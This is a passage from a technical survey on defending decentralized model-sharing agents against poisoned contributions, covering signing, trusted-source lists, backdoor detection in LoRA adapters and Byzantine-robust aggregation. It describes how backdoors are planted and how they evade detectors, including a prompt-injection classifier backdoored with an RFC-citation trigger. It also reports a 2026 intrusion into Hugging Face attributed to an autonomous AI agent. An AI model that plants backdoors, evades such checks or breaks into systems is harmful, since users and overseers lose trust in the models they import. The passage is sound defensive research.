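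Signed messages also help against a Byzantine peer. Suppose B signs two different masks as "version 7" and sends one to A and the other to D. If A and D compare them, they can prove that B sent conflicting versions. Without signatures, B could claim that A or D had forged its copy.

### Abandoned names on model hubs

A list that identifies trusted sources by name, without keys, can fail even when every source on it is honest. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed this on Hugging Face, where a model's address combines its author's account name with the model's name. After an author deleted their account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model to the same address. Software that requested the model by name would then download the attacker's version.

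Users might notice when an author deletes an account, because requests for its models fail until someone else registers the name. They have less warning if the author first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so they keep working after the author deletes the old account. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect breaks and the same requests return the attacker's model.

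Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found models whose authors' accounts had been deleted on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When the platforms deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be registered again. These attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers did not report anyone else using the method. They planted code, but an attacker could deliver poisoned parameters the same way.

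Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared, so that users can't deploy them. Saraf and Balassiano advise users to pin each import to a specific recorded version and to keep checked copies in their own storage. Pinning works for a model that rarely changes, but it is little use to agents that import a peer's latest mask every few iterations, because every mask is new. Those agents need to tie the source to a key instead.

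That key must not depend on a reusable name either. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub automatically signs uploads with the uploader's hub identity. If such a hub let new users take over deleted names, they might obtain valid certificates under those names. A permanent account number in the certificate would prevent this.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It had also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. It was still assessing whether partner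 or customer data had been affected.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face stated that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets but had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

The incident is therefore not a documented case of model poisoning. But users of unsigned models had to rely largely on the hub's own investigation. If the publishers had signed those models, users with a key obtained from outside the hub could have checked for themselves that their copies were unchanged.

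### Expiry and revocation

Each entry on the list of trusted sources should expire unless someone renews it. A yearly review lets the operator check whether a source has changed owners, stopped maintaining its models, or begun importing from others.

A Sigstore signature can remain valid after its short-lived certificate expires, because Sigstore is designed to spare publishers from frequently re-signing old files. A poisoned adapter with such a signature will keep passing the check. To reject it, the receiver has to remove the source's identity from the list or block the file.

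Contributions signed before a compromise are harder to deal with. In a mailing-list discussion published by Openwall (2026), one participant listed among the unsolved problems how to revoke a signature on malware after a timestamping service has confirmed its date. Suppose an intruder steals a source's key on 3 March and the source discovers the theft on 20 March. A receiver can keep contributions with an independent timestamp from before 3 March and reject the rest. It can't rely on the signer's own date, because the thief can write any date. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the safest course is to reject everything until the source has checked its old contributions and signed them with a new key. A public log makes that check easier because it can help identify what a compromised account signed, as Sigstore notes.

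The receiver also has to learn of the revocation. If each copy of the list is valid for two days, an attacker who blocks updates can keep an old copy in use for at most two days. However, an agent that is out of contact for a week must stop importing when its copy expires. Revocation also doesn't remove a contribution that the receiver has already merged into its own parameters.

### Who keeps the list

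If each of twelve agents keeps a private list of five sources, their operators have 60 admission decisions to make. A bad decision directly exposes only one agent, but news of a compromise has to reach all twelve. With one shared list of five sources, the collective makes five decisions and can remove a source for all the agents at once. However, one bad addition exposes all twelve, and whoever can edit the list becomes an obvious target. Requiring several people to approve each change reduces that risk.

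A central hub can distribute contributions without deciding whom to trust. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model holds only if the source signs before uploading and the receiver has learned the source's key from somewhere other than the hub. If the hub both issues identities and signs uploads, as in the Kaggle prototype, an intruder who breaks into it could sign as any of its users.

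Agents can also pass on trust by recommendation, so that A admits C because B vouches for it. This saves A work, but B may train good adapters and still be bad at judging those of other agents. UAPI Group's *UAPI.11 File Hierarchy for the Verification of OS Artifacts (VOA)*, a specification for operating systems, separates these roles by using some keys to verify files and others to establish which file-verifying keys are authentic. A collective could likewise accept recommendations only from a few named sources, and not from the sources they recommend. Otherwise, if five sources each recommend five new ones, A has 30 sources, and if each of the 25 new sources recommends five more, A has 155. A compromised source could also recommend any number of Sybil identities.

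Trust can spread through training even when no agent recommends another. If B imports parameters from C and sends A the result, A depends on C even if A never approved C as a source. Saraf and Balassiano found the same dependence in commercial catalogues, where a Vertex AI customer could receive a Hugging Face model without dealing with Hugging Face.

CoSAI's remedy is to link each model's signature to those of the models and data it was built from, so that a receiver can reject a contribution if any of these are not on its trusted list. However, B writes this record itself and could leave something out. In MOSAIC, where masks incorporate earlier imports, a complete record might list most of the collective after several rounds.

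### How long the list should be

Every added source is another place where an intruder can get in. If each of $n$ sources has an independent chance $p$ of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The table uses $p$ = 2%, chosen for illustration. Its last column shows what the receiver might lose with a short list, assuming that each source independently has a 15% chance of holding the skill the receiver needs.

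| Sources on the list | At least one compromised in a year | At least one has the needed skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 5 | 10% | 56% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 20 | 33% | 96% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99% |

Going from five sources to twenty raises the chance of finding the skill by 40 percentage points and the chance of a compromise by 24. Going from twenty to fifty raises the first by about 4 points and the second by about 30. An operator can do better than either expansion by choosing sources that suit the receiver's tasks, since five such sources may cover more of what it needs than twenty chosen only for their security.

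Sources are rarely independent. If five of them share a hosting company, and an intruder has a separate 2% chance each year of taking over that company, the yearly chance of at least one compromise rises only from 10% to 11%. But a break-in at the company could compromise all five at once, leaving the receiver with no reliable source to compare them with.

A compromised source harms the receiver only if the receiver imports from it before removing it. Suppose the receiver imports from each source once every 90 days and removes a compromised source within 9 days. If the timing is random, about one compromise in ten leads to a poisoned import. The yearly chance of at least one such import is then about 1% with five sources and 4% with twenty. An agent that imports several times a day gets almost no protection from the gap between imports, so it has more reason to keep its list of sources short.

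How much knowledge agents lose with a short list of trusted sources depends on the tasks, as it did for the isolated agents in the MOSAIC experiments. They should lose less than isolated agents do, since they still receive some imports. CoSAI, OpenSSF and NVIDIA explain how signing works and report some adoption, but none reports a controlled test of how many poisoned contributions a list keeps out. The loss is easier to measure, because an operator can train the same agents with all peers, with only the listed sources, and with no imports, and compare their returns.

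## Testing each contribution before use

A trusted source can unintentionally send a poisoned contribution, so a receiver should test contributions even from peers on its trusted list. In this step, called link validation, the receiver can run the contribution and watch its behaviour, or inspect the parameters without running them.

### The basic procedure

1. The receiver loads the contribution into a separate copy of its model, in a process with no network access and no passwords. It records the hash of the files, so that it later installs exactly what it tested.
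2. It runs the copy on held-out data, meaning examples of its own task that it has never trained on or sent to anyone. An agent that learns by reinforcement runs the policy in a simulator.
3. It runs its current model on the same inputs and compares the results.
4. It accepts the contribution, accepts it with a reduced weight, or rejects it.

In MOSAIC, testing each mask before use would replace the score a peer reports with one the receiver measures. If a peer reports 0.6 but its mask earns 0.05 in the simulator, the receiver can discard the mask.

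Small tests are noisy. A policy that succeeds half the time can show a success rate from about 30% to 70% over 20 episodes. Comparing both models on the same inputs reduces the noise, because only the inputs on which they differ matter. Suppose that in 500 cases the current model alone is right in 30 and the import alone is right in 18. If the models were equally good, the gap between these counts would have a standard deviation of √48 ≈ 6.9. The gap of 12 is 1.7 times that, which is weak evidence of harm. The receiver could test more cases or give the import a lower weight, although a lower weight won't necessarily disable a backdoor.

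A mask that does badly on the receiver's task can still be worth importing as a starting point, like the masks from easier tasks on MOSAIC's image benchmark. To detect this benefit, the receiver can briefly train two copies of its model, one with the import and one without, and compare them. That takes an extra training run for every contribution, which is too much computation for agents that request new masks every 10 iterations.

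### Rejecting contributions that lower performance

Reject on negative influence (RONI) began as a defence against poisoned training data. The defender trains one model on trusted data and another on the same data plus the untrusted examples. If the second model does significantly worse on a validation set, the defender rejects those examples.

Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing in the Dark*, adapted RONI to parameter updates. In their system, TorMentor, anonymous clients train a shared model through a neutral broker, and the organiser of the training supplies a validation set. At random moments the broker sends every client the same snapshot $M$ of the model. Each client $c$ returns an update $\Delta_c$, and the broker measures its harm as

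$$h_c = \text{err}(M + \Delta_c) - \text{err}(M).$$

If the error rises from 20% to 23%, the harm is 3 percentage points. The broker adds up each client's harm over time. Once the total passes a threshold, the client must solve harder computational puzzles before it can send further updates, which slows it down. Clients can't distinguish these checks from ordinary requests, so an attacker can't behave well only when the broker is checking. The published pseudocode subtracts the errors in the opposite order but still penalises high totals, so implementing it as written would punish the helpful clients.

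Fung and colleagues tested TorMentor with eight clients training a simple model to predict credit card defaults. When a quarter of the clients poisoned the model, training still converged, but more slowly. When half did, the model began to deteriorate, but it recovered after the broker raised the puzzle difficulty for all the poisoners within 30 seconds. When three quarters did, they badly damaged the model within 20 seconds, before the puzzles could slow them down.

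A strict threshold also flags honest clients. In another test, every client was honest but added random noise to its updates to protect its data. With a threshold of 0.5% and the stronger of two noise levels, the broker flagged every client and training failed. In a collective, differences between honest peers' tasks could have the same effect.

Fung and colleagues point out that a malicious organiser could supply a junk validation set to make the defence penalise honest clients. An agent that tests imports on its own data avoids this problem.

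### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data differently. The server in a federated learning system collects a small clean dataset and trains on it to produce its own update, $g_0$. It then gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score based on its direction:

$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big).$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. A client that sends (6, 8) gets a score of 1, and its update shrinks to (3, 4). A client that sends (0, 10) gets 0.8, and its update shrinks to (0, 5). A client that sends (4, −3) gets no weight because its update is at right angles to the server's. The weighted average is about (1.7, 4.4).

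Cao and colleagues reported that, with fewer than 100 trusted examples and 40 to 60% of clients malicious, the trained models could be as accurate as those produced by ordinary averaging without an attack. A peer in a collective could take the server's role by computing a reference update from its own data. But comparing other updates with this reference makes sense only if they start from the same model and serve the same task, so an honest peer with a different task could easily score near zero.

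A high score also leaves room for hidden changes. An update with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the reference still has a component perpendicular to the reference that is 31% as long as the whole update, since √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. An attacker could use that component for a backdoor.

### MURMURA's compatibility score

A peer's model can get some answers right by luck, even if it has never seen data like the receiver's. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*, therefore combine accuracy with the model's uncertainty. In their system, MURMURA, a classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class. If there are $K$ classes and the evidence adds up to $E$, the uncertainty is

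$$u = \frac{K}{K + E}.$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. With six classes and total evidence of 24, it is 6/30 = 0.2.

The receiver runs the peer's model on up to 100 of its own validation samples and calculates the average uncertainty $\bar u$ and the accuracy $a$. The compatibility score is

$$s = (1-\bar u)\,(w\,a + 1 - w),$$

where $w$ sets the importance of accuracy and is 0.5 by default. If $\bar u$ exceeds 0.7, MURMURA also multiplies the score by $e^{-(\bar u - 0.7)}$. A peer with an accuracy of 0.8 and an average uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.72.

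Under the default settings, a peer needs a score of at least 0.15 to pass at the start of training and about 0.25 at the end. The receiver averages the models that pass, weighted by their scores, and then averages the result equally with its own model. If no peer passes, it keeps its own model unchanged.

Rangwala and colleagues tested MURMURA on 30 simulated devices that learned to recognise physical activities from wearable sensors. All the devices were honest, because the researchers were studying differences in their data. When each device had data mainly from one or two activities, MURMURA's accuracy averaged 86% over three datasets, compared with 68% for plain averaging. UBAR, which filters models by distance and then by loss, averaged 83% and beat MURMURA on one dataset.

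A hostile peer could exploit the default formula. A model that is wrong on every sample but has an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and passes. An attacker can lower the uncertainty by scaling up the outputs of the model's last layer, because the evidence grows exponentially with them. If the receiver admits this model along with one from an honest peer that scores 0.72, the wrong model supplies about 18% of the receiver's new parameters.

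Raising $w$ to 0.9 would reduce the wrong model's score to 0.08, below the threshold. Rangwala and colleagues found that accuracy with honest peers barely changed as $w$ varied between 0.3 and 0.9, so this precaution seems to have little downside. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) presents DMTT, which uses the score as one of several checks against hostile peers.

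### Why tests on clean data miss backdoors

These checks test for poor performance, an unusual training direction or high uncertainty on ordinary data. A well-made backdoor may cause none of these, and the receiver's test data is unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test of $n$ inputs includes at least one input with the trigger with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$, the same formula as for compromised sources.

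If a trigger occurs in one input in 100,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 inputs. Even that test would include only about three triggered inputs on average, and three odd answers would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary mistakes. The trigger's rarity does not protect the model once it is in use, because an attacker who can send inputs to the model can include the trigger every time.

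Lelle (2026) showed in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that testing an adapter on clean inputs can reveal little about whether it has a backdoor. The study used adapters that fitted a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to detect prompt injections, inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. When an injection contained the trigger, a citation of an internet standard ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), the adapter made the model label it as harmless.

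Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. The trigger then worked on all 60 injections in the test set. On the 116 test prompts without the trigger, the adapter's accuracy was 95.7%, the same as an adapter trained without poison. A larger base model made the attack easier. With 15 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 31% on the smaller one.

### Searching for the trigger

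A receiver can improve its chances of catching a poisoned adapter by adding suspicious phrases to its test inputs. Lelle built a detector that puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels them harmless. It then subtracts the average rate across all phrases from the highest rate. The difference was 0.70 (1.00 minus 0.30) for an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples and 0.02 for a clean adapter.

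The receiver doesn't need to guess the exact trigger. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFC documents set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average, compared with 17% for citations of other technical standards in the same format. The model had learned to respond to the term "RFC", which Lelle calls token-level generalisation (a token is a word or word fragment that the model processes as a unit). This makes the backdoor easier to find if the defender's tests include the right term, but testing a few technical citations in general is not enough.

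Lelle tested the detector on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters. It flagged all 30 with no false alarms, even when its list didn't include the exact trigger. With every RFC phrase removed, it flagged 25 using the gap and 26 using the average. All the missed adapters had weak backdoors, trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Lelle set the thresholds on these same 34 adapters, so the detector may do worse on new ones.

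Other backdoors responded to different words. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the same training phrase produced a backdoor that responded to "per" at the start of a prompt, whether or not "RFC" followed. In another experiment, where Lelle used a phrase about an administrator's override as the trigger, no other category of phrase in the list activated the backdoor, and the gap statistic failed completely.

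The method also depends on recognising the attacker's output. This is simple for a classifier with two labels, because the receiver knows that an attacker would want injections to be labelled harmless. For a chat adapter, the receiver would have to notice a change in the answers, such as a recommendation for a particular brand, without knowing in advance what to look for.

### Inspecting the weights

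A defender who inspects an adapter's weights doesn't need to guess a trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a simple link between a trigger and a response may dominate the adapter's changes. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest pattern accounts for 80% of the total strength if the values are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

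Their detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices in one attention layer, a part of a language model that relates words to each other. The statistics are the largest singular value, its share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, the overall size of the change, and how many extreme entries the matrix has. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, then combines the 20 numbers into one score.

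Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. The clean adapters were for tasks including instruction following, mathematics and question answering. The detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

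The test adapters were new, but the attacks in both sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates, so the results don't show how well the detector would find a different kind of backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and suggest that an adaptive attacker could spread the malicious change over more patterns or matrices.

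Lelle also inspected weights and found a different signature. The best single statistic was how much the size of the change varied across the adapter's 196 matrices, which separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones. Measures of how far one singular value dominated the others did much worse. The largest increases were in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and the attention matrices changed less. The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads only attention matrices, so it would have nothing to examine in an adapter that changed only feed-forward layers.

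Lelle's weight statistic also depended on the base model and the adapter's rank. Its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. Receivers can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate the threshold for it, but calibration requires adapters known to be clean. The phrase test's threshold worked on the larger model without adjustment, though Lelle checked this on only one clean adapter and six trained on poisoned data.

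The table gives the results under each detector's own conditions.

| Detector | Poisoned adapters caught | False alarms | Outside those conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, phrases including RFCs | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | The gap fails on an unrelated trigger |
| Lelle, phrases without RFCs | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Weak backdoors get through |
| Lelle, weights | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | AUC of 0.65 on a larger base model |
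| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, weights | 50 of 50 per base model | 0 of 50 per base model | No test on other triggers |

PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, learns to classify adapters directly from their parameters, without a fixed set of statistics. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained and tested it on 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and reported nearly perfect accuracy in most cases. They also reported some success on types of attack absent from its training, which is better evidence of generalisation than a test with familiar triggers. But the poisoned adapters of Chen and colleagues all got past a weight detector, so a defender shouldn't expect a high score on known attacks to hold for new ones.

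### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms if poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose 1% of adapters are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 adapters, it flags 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about one in three, are correct.

In general, if $b$ is the share of poisoned adapters, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

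$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The table shows how much this depends on quantities that a receiver may not know well. The detection rate is 95% throughout.

| Adapters that are poisoned | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

A detector with a 5.8% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, which is where the 5.8% comes from. With only 4 clean adapters, a detector with a 53% false-alarm rate would have about the same chance of raising none. A perfect result on either number of adapters therefore can't establish that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a large collective.

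The last row of the table could describe a receiver that imports only from carefully chosen sources. Its source list already excludes most poisoned contributions, so nearly all the remaining alarms are false.

Rejecting every flagged adapter may still be sensible. In the example with 10,000 adapters, the receiver would lose 2% of the clean ones, and only 5 of the 9,707 that pass would be poisoned. If other peers offer the same skills, the loss is small. Blaming the sender after one alarm is much riskier. With a 2% false-alarm rate, an honest peer that sends 50 contributions has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

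With a second detector, the receiver can reject an adapter only when both detectors raise an alarm, which gives fewer false alarms but misses more poison, or when either does, which has the opposite effect. In Lelle's tests, six adapters were each missed by at least one version of the phrase test when the test's list contained no RFC phrases, and the weight statistic caught all six. The two detectors' scores were correlated, however, so the receiver can't multiply their error rates as if they were independent.

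All these calculations are valid only if the detection rate holds for the attack in question. If an attacker has designed a backdoor to avoid the detector, passing the test is almost no evidence that the adapter is safe.

### Repairing a suspicious adapter

A receiver may want to keep a suspicious adapter if no other peer offers the skill. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to suppress backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests. Their method needs a trusted base model, but not the trigger or any poisoned examples.

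1. The receiver runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and records the internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next.
2. At each of the last eight layers, it subtracts the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. The result is the refusal direction, which is associated with refusing a request.
3. It repeats this with the adapter loaded and compares the two directions. In tests on one base model, backdoored adapters shifted the direction more than a clean adapter did.
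4. Whenever the model runs, the patch adds a vector to the activations at those layers. The vector follows mainly the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller correction for the adapter's own direction.

Huo and colleagues tested the patch on mathematics adapters with five kinds of backdoor. The figures are averages over the five.

| Base model | Attack success, unpatched | Attack success, patched | Maths accuracy, unpatched | Maths accuracy, patched |
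|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 39% | 72% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 71% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 50% | 60% | 57% |

Further training on clean data left average attack success higher, between 73% and 79%. The patch also took only about 15 seconds to build on one of the Llama models. But attacks still worked 39 to 50% of the time after patching, which is a serious danger, so the receiver shouldn't treat a patched adapter as clean.

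The method relies on a tendency to refuse, so there is no obvious way to apply it to a navigation mask or an image adapter. It also may not help against a backdoor that makes a model recommend a brand, because that trigger does not override a refusal. The patch leaves the adapter's parameters unchanged, so if the receiver passes the adapter on without the patch, the next agent gets the full backdoor.

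### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two kinds of tester, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their first result concerns testers who can run a model but can't read its parameters. The attacker adds a component to a classifier that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the output if they do. The attacker, who has the private key, can slightly alter an input so that it contains a valid signature. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

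This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does a receiver that checks a signed contribution. It holds no matter how many inputs the tester chooses, provided the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. Someone who reads the parameters may still be able to find the added component.

The second result covers testers who can read every parameter and all the training data. It applies to one kind of model, which passes its input through a layer of random weights and trains only the part that follows. A malicious trainer chooses random weights that contain a secret pattern but look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one layer of random weights, under a different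 assumption.

These proofs rule out a test that runs in reasonable time and is guaranteed to find every backdoor. But the detectors of Lelle and of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught many backdoors that came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. The second proof also doesn't cover LoRA adapters trained in the usual way on a large language model, so inspecting weights is still worthwhile.

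A receiver can sometimes prevent such a backdoor even when it cannot detect one. The second proof does not cover masks over a random backbone like MOSAIC's, but letting one agent choose the backbone's weights would be an unnecessary risk. The agents could jointly choose a random seed and generate the backbone from it. Each agent could then check that its copy is correct.

Another option is to disrupt the trigger when the model runs. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to several copies of the input and combining the model's outputs. This can neutralise a backdoor whose trigger makes only small changes to an input, because the noise destroys the exact details the trigger depends on. It is less effective against a trigger that makes large changes, and too much noise makes the model worse at its ordinary task.

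## Limiting how far a contribution can move the receiver

A poisoned contribution that gets past a receiver's tests does less damage if the receiver limits how far any contribution can move its parameters. The receiver can do this by replacing the plain average in gossip averaging with a rule that gives extreme values little or no influence. It doesn't have to decide which peers are malicious, and most of these rules take little compute because the receiver doesn't have to run the models it receives. They work best when honest peers train similar models for the same task.

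### Why a plain average fails

Suppose each model has a single parameter. The receiver holds 1.0, its honest neighbours send 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and a dishonest one sends 10. Including the dishonest value raises the mean from 1.05 to 2.84.

The liar can produce any mean it wants. The honest values add up to 4.2, so the liar can make the mean 5 by sending 20.8. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that only adds up contributions with fixed weights can tolerate even one Byzantine peer, because a liar given a smaller weight can compensate by sending a larger number.

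A liar can also influence peers that it has no direct link to. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the liar must add to its message to shift such a peer. If every peer has four neighbours and averages equally over five values, each step divides the added amount by five. To shift a peer three links away by 1, the liar must add 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

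### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the receiver sorts the values of each parameter separately and takes the middle one. In the example, the sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, so the median is 1.1.

For the trimmed mean, the receiver drops the $b$ lowest and $b$ highest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted values of one parameter, the result is

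$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(j)}.$$

With $b = 1$, the receiver drops 0.9 and 10, and the mean of the other three is also 1.1.

Both rules treat each parameter separately, although a network's output depends on its parameters in combination. The coordinate-wise median can therefore be a model that no agent trained. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

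Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by selecting one complete model. If at most $f$ of the $n$ models are malicious, the receiver gives each model $x_j$ the score

$$s(j) = \sum_{l \in C_j} \lVert x_j - x_l \rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other models closest to it. The receiver adopts the model with the lowest score. In the example, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each value is compared with its two nearest. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and 10 scores about 157. Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the software breaks ties. It requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, so five models are the minimum for coping with one liar.

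Krum compares every pair of models, so it is slow in large neighbourhoods. In a simulation with 30 agents, Guo and colleagues measured 4.36 seconds per round for Krum, compared with 0.26 for the median and 0.05 for plain averaging.

### Self-centred clipping

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) proposes a rule, originally called self-centred clipping, that keeps every contribution but limits how far each one can move the receiver.

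1. The receiver subtracts its own parameters from each neighbour's.
2. If a difference is longer than a chosen radius $\tau$, the receiver shortens it to $\tau$ and keeps its direction.
3. It multiplies each difference by the neighbour's weight and adds the results to its own parameters.

As a formula,

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{clip}\big(x_j(t) - x_i(t),\, \tau_i\big), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z.$$

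In the example, the differences are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 9. With a radius of 0.3, the receiver shortens the 9 to 0.3, so the differences add up to 0.5. With equal weights of 1/5, the receiver moves by a fifth of that sum, from 1 to 1.1, and it would move just as far if the liar sent a million.

The liar can still move the receiver by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 in every round. Suppose the four honest peers all exchange parameters with one another, and the liar has a link to each. If it sends each peer a value 0.3 above that peer's own, all four drift upwards together, so averaging among themselves doesn't pull them back. After 50 rounds they are 3.0 too high, unless training on their own data corrects the drift. The radius therefore needs to shrink as honest peers come to agree. He and colleagues proved that, with a suitable radius, the distance between the honest peers limits how far their average can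 move in one round.

### BALANCE and UBAR

BALANCE uses distance for link validation, since the receiver accepts or rejects each contribution separately. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, designed it on the assumption that honest models become more alike during training. After training on its own data in round $t$ of $T$, the receiver accepts a neighbour's model $x_j$ if

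$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert x_i \rVert.$$

It then averages the accepted models and combines the result with its own:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} x_j,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of accepted neighbours. By default, $\gamma = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

In the example, the threshold starts at 0.3. The receiver rejects 10, averages 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 to get about 1.07, and moves halfway there, to 1.03. The threshold shrinks to 0.11 by the end of training. If the honest values haven't moved closer together, the receiver also starts rejecting 1.2 after about 40% of the rounds.

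BALANCE's formula divides by the number of accepted models, so an implementation needs another rule when there are none, such as keeping the receiver's own model. The threshold must scale with the length of the receiver's parameter vector, but the simplified formula in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) omits this factor. For a model of length 20, the original formula initially allows a distance of 6, while the simplified one with the same $\gamma$ would allow only 0.3.

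UBAR, the rule that Guo and colleagues proposed, adds a performance test after a distance filter.

1. The receiver estimates what share of its neighbours is honest and shortlists that share, choosing the models closest to its own.
2. It measures the loss of each shortlisted model on a random batch of its own training data.
3. It averages the models whose loss is no higher than its own. If there are none, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss.
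4. It combines the result with its own model and takes a training step.

With three of four neighbours honest, the shortlist in the example is 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. Suppose the loss on the receiver's batch is lowest at 1.08 and rises equally on either side. The receiver's own value, 1.0, is 0.08 from that minimum, so a neighbour passes if its value lies between 1.0 and 1.16. Only 1.1 passes, so with equal weights the receiver moves to 1.05 before its training step.

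Because of the fallback in the third step, a UBAR receiver always imports something, so if all its neighbours are malicious, it imports from one of them.

### A small lie and an unusual honest peer

In a second case, the liar sends 1.3 instead of 10. In a third, an honest peer replaces the liar and sends 3.0 because its data are different. The table gives the receiver's value after one round, before any further training. BALANCE uses its starting threshold.

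| Rule | Liar sends 10 | Liar sends 1.3 | Honest peer sends 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest values | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| Plain mean of all five | 2.84 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Clipping at 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
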